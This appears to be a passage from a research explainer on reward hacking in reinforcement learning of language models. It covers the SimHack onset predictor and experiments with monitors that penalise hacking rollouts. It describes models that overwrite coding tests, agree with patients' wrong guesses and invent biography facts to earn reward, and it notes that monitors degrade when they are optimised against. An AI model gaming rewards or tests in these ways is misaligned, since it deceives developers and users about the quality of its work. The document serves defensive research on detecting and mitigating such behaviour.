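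The simulator can beat five actual runs of the same recipe at predicting median onset because it can average over 100 simulated runs with very little compute. Onset varies so much here that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile of onset, the step that 80% of runs get past without hacking taking over. This percentile matters more than the median to a developer choosing a safe time to stop. Deng and colleagues score predictions of this percentile with a loss that penalises predicting onset too late four times as heavily as predicting it too early. The loss was 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for five actual runs.

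#### What it needs

SimHack needs reference runs from the same training environment and prompt pool, with every rollout labeled as correct, a hack or something else. It therefore can't predict when a policy will find a loophole that nobody knows about.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. SimHack also needs each prompt's starting probabilities under the new policy. To estimate these, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 prompts, or about a million rollouts. About 20 average runs of the larger model would produce as many at 256 rollouts per step, although sampling takes less compute than training. Their compute comparison doesn't give a figure for this sampling. Developers can reuse the estimates for every recipe with the same starting policy, so the method makes most sense for those comparing many recipes.

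Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose among prompt orders they had designed to delay hacking. In actual training, the four selected orders delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct programs before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They did not train on the designs that SimHack ranked lower, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from SimHack's selection and how much from the designs themselves.

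The same approach could in principle work for a graded reward, since the simulator allows any number of categories. A developer could divide essays into, say, five levels of unearned bonus. But a panel would have to estimate the bonus of every essay in the reference runs, and it could easily misplace essays near the boundary between two levels.

### What a warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on what the developer can do in response. A developer who saves checkpoints regularly can return to an earlier one, so a late alarm mainly wastes computing time. In the SimHack experiments, 40 steps of the larger model took about 10 GPU-hours. Returning to a checkpoint from before the hacking is also safer than trying to train the hacking away, since the model in the PRIME experiments soon resumed hacking when the flawed tests returned. Either way, the developer has to change the reward or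 the training recipe, or the new run will probably go wrong too.

A developer can also respond automatically, by lowering the reward of every rollout that a monitor flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests this with a 4-billion-parameter model in three environments:

- In the coding environment, the model can overwrite the tests.
- In medical chat, it earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer but also half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
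- In biography writing, it earns credit for the number of facts, the share that are true and general quality, so it can raise its score by adding invented facts.

The researchers trained with GRPO for 200 or 400 steps and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, they measured the share of runs that ended up hacking and the model's performance after training with the loophole closed. They compared each intervention with a model trained without a monitor and with one trained in an environment without the loophole.

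#### How accurate a monitor has to be

The researchers isolated the effect of accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels to simulate monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. More accurate monitors led to less hacking and better performance. They explain this by comparing expected rewards. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that the model solves about 35% of problems when hacking starts to spread.

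These figures are consistent with a penalty of 3 points for every flagged rollout. If the monitor is right with probability $a$ and the model solves a share $s$ of the problems, then a hack earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average and an honest attempt earns $3s + 0.5 - 3(1-a)$, assuming that all the code compiles. The honest attempt earns more when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

At a solve rate of 35%, the monitor has to be right at least 82.5% of the time. At 20%, it has to be right 90% of the time, because a model that rarely solves the task without hacking gains more from hacking.

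This may help explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest set of problems eventually hacked, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, when few correct answers are left to compete with hacks.

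Real monitors were less effective than their accuracy suggested. Before training, a classifier on the model's activations and a language-model judge were at least as accurate as the simulated 70% monitor, but they did no better than it and sometimes worse. Optimising against a monitor can degrade it, which is a good reason to keep any early-warning monitor out of the reward. Four judges also performed about equally well in tests before training, but the model ended up solving 19.4% of problems with the best judge and 12.7% with another.

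#### When the model learns to hack progressively

Hacking develops more gradually in the medical and biography environments, so they are better guides to graded rewards. The medical model sometimes agreed with wrong guesses even before training, so checking whether a run contains any hacking would be pointless. The researchers instead measured how often the trained model hacked on new prompts. They did not report onset or lead times for these environments.

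Of the simplest monitors, the classifier had no effect on hacking in either environment, and the judge reduced it somewhat in medical chat but not in biographies. The researchers then lowered the thresholds so that the monitors flagged more responses, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and dropped the responses that the classifier flagged instead of penalising them.

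| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking rate, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Improved classifier | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Improved judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Improved classifier | −9 points |
| Biographies | Improved judge | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. For the judge in the biography environment, the lower threshold and the more capable model mattered most. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, but a false alarm about one response is much less disruptive than one that stops a whole run. A developer can therefore use a sensitive threshold for individual responses and a stricter one for deciding when to pause training.

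The classifier did poorly on biographies because it recognised 68% of invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the run. A drop in detection this large would also delay a warning. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, each percentage point of hacking raises the share of flagged responses by 0.25 points instead of 0.63, so the signal climbs about 40% as fast. With the original CUSUM settings, a ramp that the developer expected to detect at step 82 would go undetected until about step 175.
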